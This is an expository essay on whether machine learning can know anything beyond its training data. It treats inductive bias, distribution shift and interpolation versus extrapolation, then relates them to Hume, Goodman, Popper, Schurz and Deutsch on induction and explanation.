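# Whether induction and curve-fitting limit what machine learning can know beyond its training data

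## What it means to go beyond the training data

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples rather than from rules written out by engineers. Engineers take a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers and let a procedure change those numbers until the function's outputs match the examples. Image classifiers, protein-structure predictors and chatbots are all made this way, and they are useful only to the extent that they give right answers for cases the examples did not include.

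People have long disputed whether machine learning models can go beyond their training data, and how far. One criticism goes back to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that observed cases give no reason to believe anything about unobserved ones unless one already assumes that the two are alike. Another is that machine learning is curve-fitting, which means adjusting a function until its outputs match given data. These critics hold that a curve, however many adjustable numbers it has, summarises its data and contains no concept or explanation that would hold elsewhere. Defenders point to how well the models perform, and often add that Hume's argument applies to human learners too. Much of the disagreement depends on what "beyond the training data" means, because the phrase can refer to several quite different situations.

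### Fitting a model

A model in this sense is a function f_θ that turns an input x into an output, where θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a network that sorts pictures into cats and non-cats. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 numbers, and the output is a probability that it shows a cat. To fit the network one needs pictures with the right answers attached (the training data) and a loss, which is a formula for how wrong the outputs are. Where the output is a single number, a common choice is the average squared error,

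L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

with yᵢ the right answer for the i-th of n examples. Training consists of a very large number of small changes to θ, each of which lowers the loss a little.

Freeborn also trained a network with 697 parameters, small enough to inspect, to learn the shape of a hilly surface from 262,144 points in 4,000 passes through the data. The network produced a surface of flat facets joined at their edges, because each of its units computes a function with a single kink. Any network built from such units computes a similar patchwork, usually in far more dimensions. Freeborn therefore grants that neural networks are, in a literal sense, sophisticated curve fitters, but what follows from that is contested.

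A low training loss doesn't show that a model can handle new cases, since a table that stored every training example would have a loss of zero. Engineers therefore keep some examples back as test data. Correct performance on cases outside the training data is called generalisation. Test scores are usually interpreted under the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that training and test cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, a test works like an opinion poll. If a classifier errs on 5% of 10,000 test pictures, its error rate on the whole distribution is very probably within half a percentage point of 5%. This follows from ordinary sampling statistics, whatever the network has learned, but the estimate doesn't apply to pictures from any other source. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson,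 Lee and Li (2026) compare testing under this assumption to an exam that contains only the types of problem the class has covered.

### Three points and many curves

Suppose the training data are the three points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The rule x² fits them exactly. So does

x² + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At x = 4 the added term is 6c, so x² predicts 16 and its rivals predict 16 + 6c: 22 if c is 1, and 4 if c is −2. Some choice of c yields any prediction one likes, and all of these curves have a training loss of zero. A fourth point at (4, 16) would eliminate every rival in this family, and one could then write down a new family with an extra factor of (x − 4). That many incompatible rules fit any finite set of data is known as underdetermination.

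Known data points don't determine a function's values between them or beyond them. The rule x² + c·sin(πx) agrees with x² at every whole number but differs from it by c at x = 2.5, between two of the examples. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) points out that infinitely many functions pass through the known points, both in the gaps and in the regions outside, and that people narrow them down by preferring smooth or simple functions or by assigning prior probabilities.

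A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. The term comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose 1980 definition, quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), was "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Every learner that predicts anything at x = 4 has one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a version that is easy to compute. The curve is a polynomial with coefficients w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, and the loss includes a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1. This penalizes coefficients on higher powers more heavily without ruling out any curve.

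With γ = 2, and considering only cubics that pass exactly through the three points, the penalty is smallest at c ≈ 0.06, which gives a prediction of about 16.3 at x = 4. A learner that instead minimised the number of non-zero coefficients would choose x² and predict 16. Both rules favour simplicity, but they give different predictions. In a neural network, the bias comes from less visible sources, including the arrangement of the layers and the training procedure, but it has the same function. Whether a given bias is justified is Hume's question again, and the "no-free-lunch" theorems give it a mathematical form.

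### Ways of leaving the data

The training distribution is the probability distribution that a model's training examples are drawn from. It has two parts, how often each input x occurs, p(x), and how likely each output y is for that input, p(y|x). A new example from the same distribution is beyond the training data only in the weakest sense, since neither part has changed. An example is out of distribution if it comes from a different distribution, whether p(x), p(y|x) or both have changed.

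New data may contain the same kinds of case as the training data, but in different proportions. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) report on a model that classified land use from satellite images. It was right for 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Its accuracy would therefore be 53% on a set with nine-tenths of its images from the Americas and the rest from Africa, and 44% on a set with equal shares. But if no type of case becomes more than ten times as common as it was in training, errors cannot become more than ten times as common either. Aaronson and colleagues use a ratio of this sort to extend the standard guarantees.

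The relation between input and output may also change. This is concept shift, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. A classifier that learned from astronomy texts written before 2006 would label Pluto a planet. That answer is now wrong even though the inputs are familiar, and training on more text from before 2006 would only have made the classifier more confident in it.

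A model goes furthest beyond its training data when it faces cases outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of cases to which the distribution gives any probability. Training never shows the right answer for cases outside the support, however many examples it uses. A theorem in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) covers distributions that can supply infinitely many different examples and still leave out exactly those on which two candidate rules disagree.

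Being outside the support of the training data is a poor measure of difficulty. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on pictures whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. A picture with a yellow pixel there lies outside the support, and the rule "reverse the answer if the pixel is yellow" fits the training data as well as the intended rule, but nobody expects a real network to learn it. By contrast, Koh and colleagues test tumour detectors on tissue slides from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. These slides look much like the training slides to a layman, but the detectors are less accurate on them.

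### Why "models only interpolate" is ambiguous

Critics often put their case geometrically: models interpolate between their examples and cannot extrapolate past them. To make this exact one needs the convex hull of the training set, meaning all the weighted averages of its points with weights that are not negative and sum to 1. For points on a sheet of paper it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Interpolation is then prediction inside the hull and extrapolation is prediction outside it. (Here the words describe geometry; more loosely, extrapolation is prediction for cases outside the range or structure the training data cover.)

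Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, apply this definition to high-dimensional data, starting from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100 that is about 11 trillion points, and for d = 784, the number of pixels in a small picture, it is around 10¹¹⁵. A new point falls outside the hull if it is even slightly more extreme than every training point in any one direction, and high-dimensional space has a great many directions.

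The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes to represent each picture, and tested random selections of them. With 10 numbers, at least 90% of test pictures fell inside the hull on each of three standard image collections. With 30, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%. Networks do well on ordinary test sets like these, so if extrapolating means predicting outside the hull, successful models extrapolate nearly all the time. The researchers conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a model generalises.

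Defenders of the interpolation view reply that the convex hull is the wrong geometry. No point on a circle lies in the hull of other points on the circle, yet any new point lies between two neighbours if one measures along the curve. Many researchers believe that natural data lie on a manifold, a curved surface of few dimensions inside the huge space of possible inputs. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet describes deep networks as interpolating on such a manifold and says their answers stop making sense away from it.

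Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested the idea on small image classifiers by compressing the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. Four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve accuracy, and in those dimensions most test pictures did lie inside the convex hull of the training data. Even there, closeness to a training example predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. Freeborn thinks both camps are probably right, each about the space it considers, and that seems fair. The manifold version still needs a way to locate the manifold in advance. If a model's success on an unusual case counts as proof that the case was on the manifold, no result could refute the claim that models only interpolate.

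*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines interpolation as staying within the support of the training distribution. On that definition every i.i.d. test is a test of interpolation, so the slogan would be trivially true of every success on such a test. Ord calls it extrapolation when a point outside the hull lies on the line or plane that the data span, and "hyperpolation" when it lies off it. In Ord's example, measurements are taken along a single line across a plane, and their heights follow cos(√(x² + 400)). The 400 can be explained as 20², the squared distance of the line from some centre, which makes the measurements a slice of a simple ripple pattern over the whole plane, cos(√(x² + y²)). Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same slice, but a preference for simplicity selects the ripple, and so predicts heights in a direction for which there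 were no data.

Freeborn recounts an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus which shows that whether an input is outside the training data can depend on the choice of coordinates. A small network was trained to copy its input, using only even numbers as examples. It did well on other even numbers nearby but produced nonsense for odd ones. If the input is a single quantity, 5 is within the data because it lies between 4 and 6. If the input is a string of binary digits, the last digit was 0 in every example, so every odd number is outside both the hull and the support.

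This ambiguity still causes errors. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) takes the convex hull of the training set as the limit of what language models can do and predicts catastrophic failure outside it. That hypothesis is at least meaningful for an experiment with a few physical settings. But the paper extends the criterion to the high-dimensional space in which a language model represents text. If the result of Balestriero and colleagues carries over to that space, nearly every new sentence is outside the hull, including those that models handle without trouble.

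### The training distribution of a language model

These definitions fit large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, even less well. Developers first pretrain the model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Developers usually then fit the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and after that use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The model generates these examples itself, so their distribution changes during training.

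Finally, the prompt, which is the text a user supplies, can include worked examples of a task, and the model's answers will often follow them although no parameter changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes this to an algorithm that the network learned in training. Ord draws a related distinction, for systems that turn a photograph into a short film, between learning a generalisation and learning to generalise. A task can be new to a model that has already learned how to pick up tasks from examples.

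Foundation models are trained in stages on different data, so there is no single distribution for a case to fall outside. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose specifying which stage's distribution a case falls outside. For example, a programming request in an odd format may be ordinary relative to the pretraining data but unlike anything in the later instruction data. If the model fails on it, the fault lies in following instructions rather than in knowledge of programming. They also count a case as out of distribution when its probability is below a threshold, instead of requiring it to lie outside the distribution's support, where the probability is zero. A threshold is hard to avoid for text, because almost any text has some small probability under a large enough scrape of the internet.

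Many developers also keep their training text secret. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that nobody can then measure how far a test problem is from what the model has seen, or rule out that the answer was in the data. Researchers who want a test that is clearly outside the training data tend to construct one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so that a model trained on them from scratch would see its first typo in the test.

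### Justification, reliability and understanding

Arguments about this tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the prediction of 16 at x = 4 is justified, meaning whether anyone has a reason to prefer it to 22 before seeing the actual value. A record of past successes does not settle this question, because relying on that record is also an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

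Whether such predictions are reliable is a separate, empirical question, which we can answer by checking how often they are right and over what range of cases. Reliability may well differ between kinds of shift. For example, a model can remain accurate when the proportions of different cases change but fail on data from a new hospital.

Conceptual understanding is different again, and here it means a grasp of principles that can be used to answer new questions. Freeborn illustrates it with planetary motion. Tycho Brahe's observations allowed good short-term forecasts of Mars's position by interpolation between recorded positions. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a principle that also applied to questions Brahe's tables did not address.

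Reliable prediction, understanding and a justification of induction do not guarantee one another. Brahe's tables were reliable over a short span with very little understanding behind them. Kepler's ellipses reflect more understanding, but they are slightly wrong everywhere because they leave out the planets' pull on one another. Even if a philosopher found a justification of induction, a hospital would still have to check whether its tumour detector worked on its own slides.

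## The problem of induction applied to learned models

Hume concluded in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and again in a shorter version in 1748, that no argument leads from past observations to conclusions about new cases. For example, bread of a certain appearance has nourished everyone who has eaten it so far, so people infer that the next loaf that looks like it will be nourishing too. Hume didn't dispute that people reason this way, or that it serves them well.

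### Hume's dilemma

*The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs Hume's argument as follows. The inference about bread presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, a principle usually called the uniformity of nature. Hume recognised two kinds of argument that might support this principle.

A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, uses reasoning alone, and one cannot deny its conclusion without contradiction. But nature could change its course without contradiction. Anyone can coherently imagine a loaf that looks like all the others but is poisonous. So no demonstrative argument establishes that nature is uniform.

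A probable argument, in Hume's terms, draws on experience. One might argue that nature will be uniform tomorrow because it has been uniform up to now. But this assumes that the future will be like the past, and that is "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question". If these are the only two kinds of argument, nothing supports uniformity or the inference about bread.

In Hume's view, people make such inferences anyway out of custom. Someone who has often felt heat near a flame comes to expect heat from the next one by instinct, not reasoning.

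### When a test score is the only evidence

Suppose a classifier has labelled 95% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and an engineer concludes from this score alone that it will do about as well on next year's pictures. Spelda and Stritecky's *Human Induction in Machine Learning* describes deployment on this basis as a contract between people and the model, and separates two inferences within it. The model infers labels for individual pictures, and the engineer infers that next year's pictures will be like those in the test, as they must be for the accuracy to carry over.

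The i.i.d. assumption is machine learning's version of the uniformity of nature. Given that assumption, the step from test score to error rate is ordinary mathematics, which Hume does not dispute. His argument applies to the assumption itself, which cannot be demonstrated because it could be false without contradiction. Camera makers could change their sensors, for example. Past deployments cannot justify the assumption without circularity. Even if the last twenty classifiers kept their accuracy after deployment, expecting the same of the twenty-first assumes uniformity among deployments.

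A weaker assumption has the same problem. Spelda and Stritecky discuss invariant risk minimisation, a training method that uses examples from several environments and keeps only the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Such a model can cope with a new distribution if that relation also holds there. The engineer's evidence that it will hold is that it has held in the environments observed so far.

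In 1947 the philosopher Donald Williams tried to justify induction without assuming anything about nature. For any classifier and any finite collection of pictures, fewer than 0.07% of the possible samples of 10,000 pictures give an error rate more than two percentage points away from the rate for the whole collection. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about sampling, and holds whatever the world is like. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proves a similar result about calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time.

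The difficulty is that the engineer's one sample consists entirely of past pictures. If the collection includes next year's pictures, nearly all of the samples counted mix past and future ones. Williams's defenders say that one may treat a sample as typical unless there is reason to suspect otherwise. They also accept that knowing a sample comes from only one part of the population is such a reason. This applies to a test set, because its pictures all come from one period.

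### A fallacy, or only a missing proof?

Every inductive inference is deductively invalid. A thousand white swans don't entail that all swans are white, and Australia turned out to have black ones. Vaden Masrani argues in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson* that the problem of induction amounts to no more than this. Someone who expects Susan to be late for work because she has been late before has given a reasonable argument, though not a proof. Masrani is right that reasoning doesn't always need entailment. But Hume's conclusion was stronger, because the second half of his dilemma also rules out any argument from experience that Susan will *probably* be late.

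P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that the demand for a justification of induction is confused. He thought that calling a belief reasonable means saying that it fits the evidence by inductive standards. Asking whether those standards are reasonable is then like asking whether a country's legal system is legal. Laurence BonJour objected that we also want to know whether conclusions that meet the standards are likely to be true. Strawson had allowed that whether induction will keep succeeding is a separate, factual question, and this seems to be the question Hume was asking.

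Deduction can't be justified without using deduction either. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts p, and accepts that p implies q, but will not accept q. Achilles keeps adding premises that say the step is allowed, and the tortoise accepts each one but still won't accept q. So if a rule of inference were fallacious whenever we couldn't justify it without using it, every rule would be fallacious. Induction still differs from deduction, because it is easy to describe a situation in which an induction fails, but nobody can describe one in which p is true, p implies q, and q is false. "Fallacy" is too strong a word for induction, but it can fail, and nobody has shown that it probably won't without assuming uniformity in some form.

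### Grue, and the choice of features

Assuming that nature is uniform is not enough to tell us what to predict, because the future resembles the past only in some respects. A 39-year-old has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but should not expect to be under 40 on the next. Ratti's *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* therefore lists two components of machine learning: the assumption of uniformity and a set of "canons" that narrow down the hypotheses compatible with it.

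Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1955) shows that the same observations can support conflicting generalizations. Call an object "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. The rule that leads from these emeralds to "all emeralds are green" also leads to "all emeralds are grue", but the two conclusions disagree about any emerald first examined after t. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) stresses that the riddle would remain even if we gave up on justifying expectations about the future, because we would still want to know what makes one statement lawlike and the other not.

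The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word defective, because which words need a time in their definitions depends on the words we start with. Suppose "grue" means green before t and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means blue before t and green afterwards. People who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards.

Simplicity doesn't settle which rule to choose either, because how simple a rule looks depends on the language used to describe it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) imagines a programming language with no built-in multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. Its users would have to write the product xy as (F(x, y) − 17x + y + x²)/2. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves a general version: given any finite data and any finite set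 of rules that fit them, each rule in the set has the shortest description in some language. Switching between two given languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, so enough data will outweigh the choice between them, but no finite amount of data is enough for every language.

The riddle also applies to labels. Suppose that all the training and test pictures date from before 2027. Let "cog" mean a cat in a picture taken before 2027 or a dog in a picture taken later. Every picture labelled "cat" in the data is also a picture of a cog, so both labels fit the data perfectly. One can construct similar labels from anything else that is constant in the data, such as the hospital or the make of camera. Lauc (2020), in *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction*, regards the no-free-lunch theorems as a formal statement of this riddle.

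In practice, a network will still label cats as cats in 2027, because it receives pixels and no date, and its architecture and training make it respond to shapes and textures. The choice of features, rather than the examples, selected "cat" over the date-dependent "cog". People largely made that choice when they designed the network and its inputs.

Goodman answered that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it in predictions, perhaps by historical accident. W. V. Quine added that evolution had shaped people's sense of similarity, because ancestors who noticed useful properties survived. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether neural networks have found other useful properties. A change too small for people to see can make a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers had attributed such errors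 to noise in the training set. But in 2019 Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on images altered in this way, and the networks classified ordinary new images well. When the researchers instead removed the imperceptible features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

Networks make successful predictions with features that humans neither perceive nor have words for. Buckner warns that some of these features may be artifacts, like lens flares in photographs, which can help with prediction but give no information about the things photographed. Spelda and Stritecky expect most of them to exist only in the training and test data. Buckner cites cross-validation in favour of the features, but it checks them against held-out parts of the same data, so it can't settle this disagreement.

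### Popper and the inductive machine

Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and denied that science needs induction. On his account, knowledge grows by conjecture and refutation, as scientists guess at a theory, deduce predictions from it, and discard it if the predictions fail. This requires only deduction, since one black swan refutes "all swans are white" although no number of white ones can establish it. He also held that nobody ever arrives at a theory by generalising from repeated observations.

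*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls machine learning "in essence, automated induction". In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) asked whether machine learning's success therefore refutes Popper, and in answer they distinguished two kinds of induction. "Baconian" induction would lead from particular observations to justified universal laws, and they agree with Popper that it doesn't exist. They accept that "statistical" induction, which estimates frequencies from samples, does exist, but it supplies useful rules of thumb rather than explanations, and only for the domain that the sample covers. For example, a careful random sample of European swans in the sixteenth century would have been 100% white, even though there were black swans in Australia.

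Nielson and Elton argue that most machine learning is a form of conjecture and refutation. Donald Campbell had extended Popper's account to all growth of knowledge, which he described as generating variants and retaining the better ones. Nielson and Elton find this pattern in neural-network training. Training tries a set of parameters, measures the loss, moves to a better set and repeats, while engineers try different settings for the whole process.

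Masrani objects that this description is loose enough to fit any algorithm. Nielson and Elton had named an exception, the naive Bayes classifier, which calculates a probability for each possible label from frequencies in the data. Masrani points out that the classifier also tries each label in turn and keeps the most probable one. Since Nielson and Elton define knowledge creation as improvement by variation and selection, such algorithms create knowledge by definition. In a reply added in September 2023, Nielson explained that he had meant to test Campbell's theory and believed he had found counterexamples to it. Elton accepted the criticisms.

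Masrani's own reconciliation comes from a passage in which Popper describes an "inductive machine". The machine counts balls of different metals and colours as they roll past a detector and discovers, for example, that steel balls always come in threes. Popper agreed that such a machine could learn from experience. It succeeds because its builders have arranged a world with the kind of regularity it looks for, and Popper insisted that nobody can find out *by induction* whether the conditions are right for using it. Masrani regards datasets as arranged worlds of this kind. On this reading, Popper's view of induction is compatible with the success of learned models. The comparison suits a curated collection of images better than a chatbot, whose users can type anything.

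The name we give to training probably matters little. Nielson and Elton mention linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and can be done in two ways. For the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), gradient descent reaches the line y = 4x − 10/3 through many small corrections. The normal equations give the same line in a single calculation, without trying or rejecting any candidates. Both methods predict about 12.7 at x = 4, and that prediction is equally justified, or unjustified, whichever method is used.

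Wesley Salmon pointed out that Popper's account also doesn't explain how to choose a theory for making predictions. At any time, many unrefuted theories contradict one another. Those three points refute neither x² nor its rival that predicts 22 instead of 16 at x = 4, and deduction gives no reason to prefer either prediction. Popper recommended the theory that had best withstood severe tests, but anyone who bases a forecast on that advice is using past performance as a guide to the future.

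### Reliable methods without a proof

Reliabilists think Hume asked for too much. In their view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. James Van Cleve applied this view to induction in 1984. The argument that induction will work because it has worked before uses induction, but it doesn't have induction's reliability as a premise. If induction is in fact reliable, the argument's conclusion is justified.

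The standard objection is that bad rules can pass the same test. A counterinductivist expects observed patterns to reverse. Counterinduction has nearly always failed, so by its own rule it should succeed from now on. An engineer who reasoned this way would deploy the model with the worst test score and cite the policy's past failures as evidence that it will now work. David Papineau replied that the inductive argument for induction is "not supposed to do very much". In his view, people who already trust induction can use the argument to check that their beliefs are consistent, but it can't persuade anyone else.

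On the reliabilist view, a pathologist can know from a detector's output that a slide shows a tumour, provided the detector is accurate on that hospital's slides. This doesn't require solving Hume's problem of induction. But a pathologist at another hospital, where the detector is inaccurate, may have read the same report of the detector's test results and still not gain knowledge from its output. Reliabilism explains how models could give us knowledge, but neither pathologist can use it to work out whether the detector is accurate on their slides.

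### Norton's local facts

John Norton denies that there is any universal rule of induction for Hume to attack. In his "material theory", particular facts about a subject justify particular inferences within it. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, recounts Norton's example of Marie Curie, who inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. A known principle of crystallography justified the inference, so she didn't need thousands of samples.

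A careful hospital would decide in much the same way whether to use a tumour detector from another hospital. The detector's test score alone is no evidence of how it will perform at the new hospital, but it is considerable evidence if both hospitals stain and scan their slides in the same way and treat similar patients. The theory also implies that there is no single answer to whether machine learning's predictions are justified, since the facts that justify them differ from one use to the next. When a developer keeps a language model's training text secret, users may be unable to say which facts would justify trusting its answer to an unusual question.

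One objection is that people also learned those facts by induction, so each fact needs support from others, which replaces the circle with a regress. Norton compares the facts to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up. He also blames Hume's problem on the habit of justifying one rule by another, and adds that if his theory failed to stop the regress, it would be no worse off than its rivals. That seems right, but it means we can use the theory to distinguish better-supported predictions from worse ones without answering someone who doubts them all.

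### What Schurz's proof covers

Gerhard Schurz tries to show that induction is optimal, meaning that no available alternative does better, instead of trying to show that it is reliable. Hans Reichenbach made a similar attempt in the 1930s, comparing induction to an operation that may not save a patient but is the only thing that could. However, an oracle might predict well in a world too disorderly for ordinary induction. Schurz addresses this by applying induction to the prediction methods themselves, which he calls meta-induction.

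Suppose that m methods each predict the next event, round after round, and that each earns a score between 0 and 1 every time. In the version that Spelda and Stritecky describe, the meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the m predictions. After n rounds, a method with total score S gets the weight e^(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m/(n + 1)). With two methods that have scored 900 and 800 over 1,000 rounds, the better one gets about 1,700 times the weight of the other. The theorem is that

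(best method's average score) − (meta-inductivist's average score) ≤ 1.78 √(ln m / n).

For two methods, the shortfall is at most 4.7 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.47 points after 100,000. The proof doesn't assume that nature is uniform, and the bound holds even if an adversary picks the events. If one of the methods is an oracle, the meta-inductivist comes to follow it.

The theorem compares the meta-inductivist only with a finite list of methods whose predictions are available. If all of those methods are useless, the meta-inductivist will be useless too. The theorem also requires a scoring rule under which the loss from averaging two predictions is never greater than the average of their separate losses. Its guarantee applies to someone who keeps checking scores and adjusting weights, so it does not cover a single trained model left to run unchanged.

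Schurz gets from meta-induction back to ordinary induction by observing that inductive methods have so far been more successful than any others. He concludes that, since it is rational to follow the method with the best record, it is rational to use induction. Tom Sterkenburg objects that this could at most justify using induction for the next prediction, because the weights given to methods may change afterwards. Bakshi argues that it doesn't justify even that much, because a method that agrees with induction up to today and departs from it tomorrow has the same record and therefore the same weight. Schurz would exclude such methods because they are more complex. Bakshi replies that preferring simple methods is itself an assumption about the world, and by Muhlstein's theorem it also depends on the choice of language.

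Spelda and Stritecky think that optimality is nonetheless the only defensible basis for the contract between people and models, and they recommend public leaderboards as records of success. They also consider cases where predictions can't be checked against the true answers, as when astronomers use learned models to reconstruct images of distant objects from sparse radio-telescope data, or geoscientists use them to reconstruct ancient climates. Researchers judge these models on synthetic data or on data from the here and now. The theorem remains true, but "best so far" now means best on the substitute data. Adversaries create a related problem because they can alter the target after the test, so a model is optimal only relative to present beliefs about what they will do. If the true answers arrive late, the meta-inductivist can temporarily do worse than the bound and catch up later.

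### The parity reply

Hume's argument applies to human predictions as well as machine predictions. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* points out that any prediction about the future relies on an inductive assumption, and Spelda and Stritecky say that the distinction between human and machine inference is irrelevant to justification. If Hume showed that a network's label for a new picture is unjustified, he showed the same about an astronomer's forecast of the next eclipse, so anyone who still trusts astronomers can't reject the network on Hume's grounds alone. Bertrand Russell thought that if the problem of induction had no solution, there would be "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity" (quoted in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, 2026).

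This parity reply doesn't justify either practice, and people could still be much more or much less reliable than networks. But it means a critic who claims a limit peculiar to machines has to add a premise about how machines differ from people.

One such premise is that evolution has fitted people's sense of similarity to the world, while a network starts with no such sense. Muhlstein's account of learning casts doubt on the claim about networks. Researchers choose a network's structure and training settings based on what has worked before, and on beliefs they get from science, culture and evolution, so the network also starts with inherited assumptions. Experiments in which the training data fit two different rules directly test how well those assumptions work on new cases.

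A follower of Popper would say instead that people make conjectures and machines only generalise. But the regression example suggests that how someone arrived at a rule doesn't determine whether its predictions are justified, so a Popperian needs to explain what a conjecture has that a fitted rule lacks. The physicist David Deutsch's answer is that good explanations, unlike mere prediction rules, have "reach" beyond the cases that prompted them. This is a claim about explanation, and someone who thinks Hume's problem has been solved could still accept it.

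## The argument that curve-fitting cannot yield explanations or causes

Hume's argument applies to people as well as machines, so critics who think machine learning has a limit of its own need a further premise. Deutsch's premise is about what explanations are and where they come from. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds that language models lack a kind of inference that new theories require. The computer scientist Judea Pearl starts from the difference between observing something and changing it, and his is the only one of the three arguments that rests on a theorem.

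### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch set out this view of explanation in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Applied to machine learning, the argument goes as follows.

1. Knowledge that holds for new kinds of case consists of explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that one can't change their details without spoiling their account of the facts.
2. People don't extract such explanations from data. They guess them, and then criticise and test the guesses.
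3. Machine learning extracts patterns from data and does nothing else.
4. Therefore machine learning doesn't produce knowledge that holds for new kinds of case.

Deutsch's example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year when a marriage contract requires her daughter to rejoin Hades in the underworld. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, points out that the myth would explain winter equally well with a different deity or a different contract. The astronomical explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted about 23 degrees, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. A different angle would give different lengths of day, which anyone can measure. The tilt also implies that Australia has its summer during the Greek winter. Nothing in the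 myth suggests this, though a storyteller who learned of it could easily change the myth to fit.

This is what Deutsch means by reach. Habaraduwa contrasts it with generalisation inside the training distribution. General relativity implied black holes long before anyone had observed one, while learned models can fail when someone slightly alters a medical image or a video game. On this view, a trained network doesn't explain a phenomenon and itself needs explaining. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, compare AI to a calculator, which helps scientists but formulates no explanations.

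A fitted model is easy to vary when its predictions can be changed without worsening its fit to the data. For example, curves that pass exactly through (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) can take any value at x = 4. A large network can likewise be varied in a great many ways while still fitting its training data, so if its predictions have any reach beyond that data, the reach comes from the network's inductive bias.

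One of Habaraduwa's examples shows how much a bias can do. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi recorded the asteroid Ceres 22 times before losing it in the Sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted the six numbers that describe an orbit to these observations and predicted where Ceres would reappear, and astronomers found it close to that place at the end of the year. Habaraduwa counts this as mere prediction and locates the explanation in Kepler's laws. But the curve Gauss fitted to a short arc was accurate far outside it because it had the form that Kepler's laws require. A polynomial fitted to the same points would have predicted a path into deep space. So a fitted curve can reach beyond its data if the function has the right form. A neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded region, including Kepler's, but Gauss started with the ellipse, and a machine would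 have to find it unaided.

One reply is that machines can search for such forms by trial and error. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model writes variants of a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best become the starting point for more variants. At the start nobody has examples of good programs for the problem, so the system doesn't generalise from them. The variants are conjectures, if a conjecture is a proposal that may be wrong and is dropped when it fails. Masrani's objection that almost any algorithm fits such a description is weaker here, because the proposals are complete programs that people can read and criticise.

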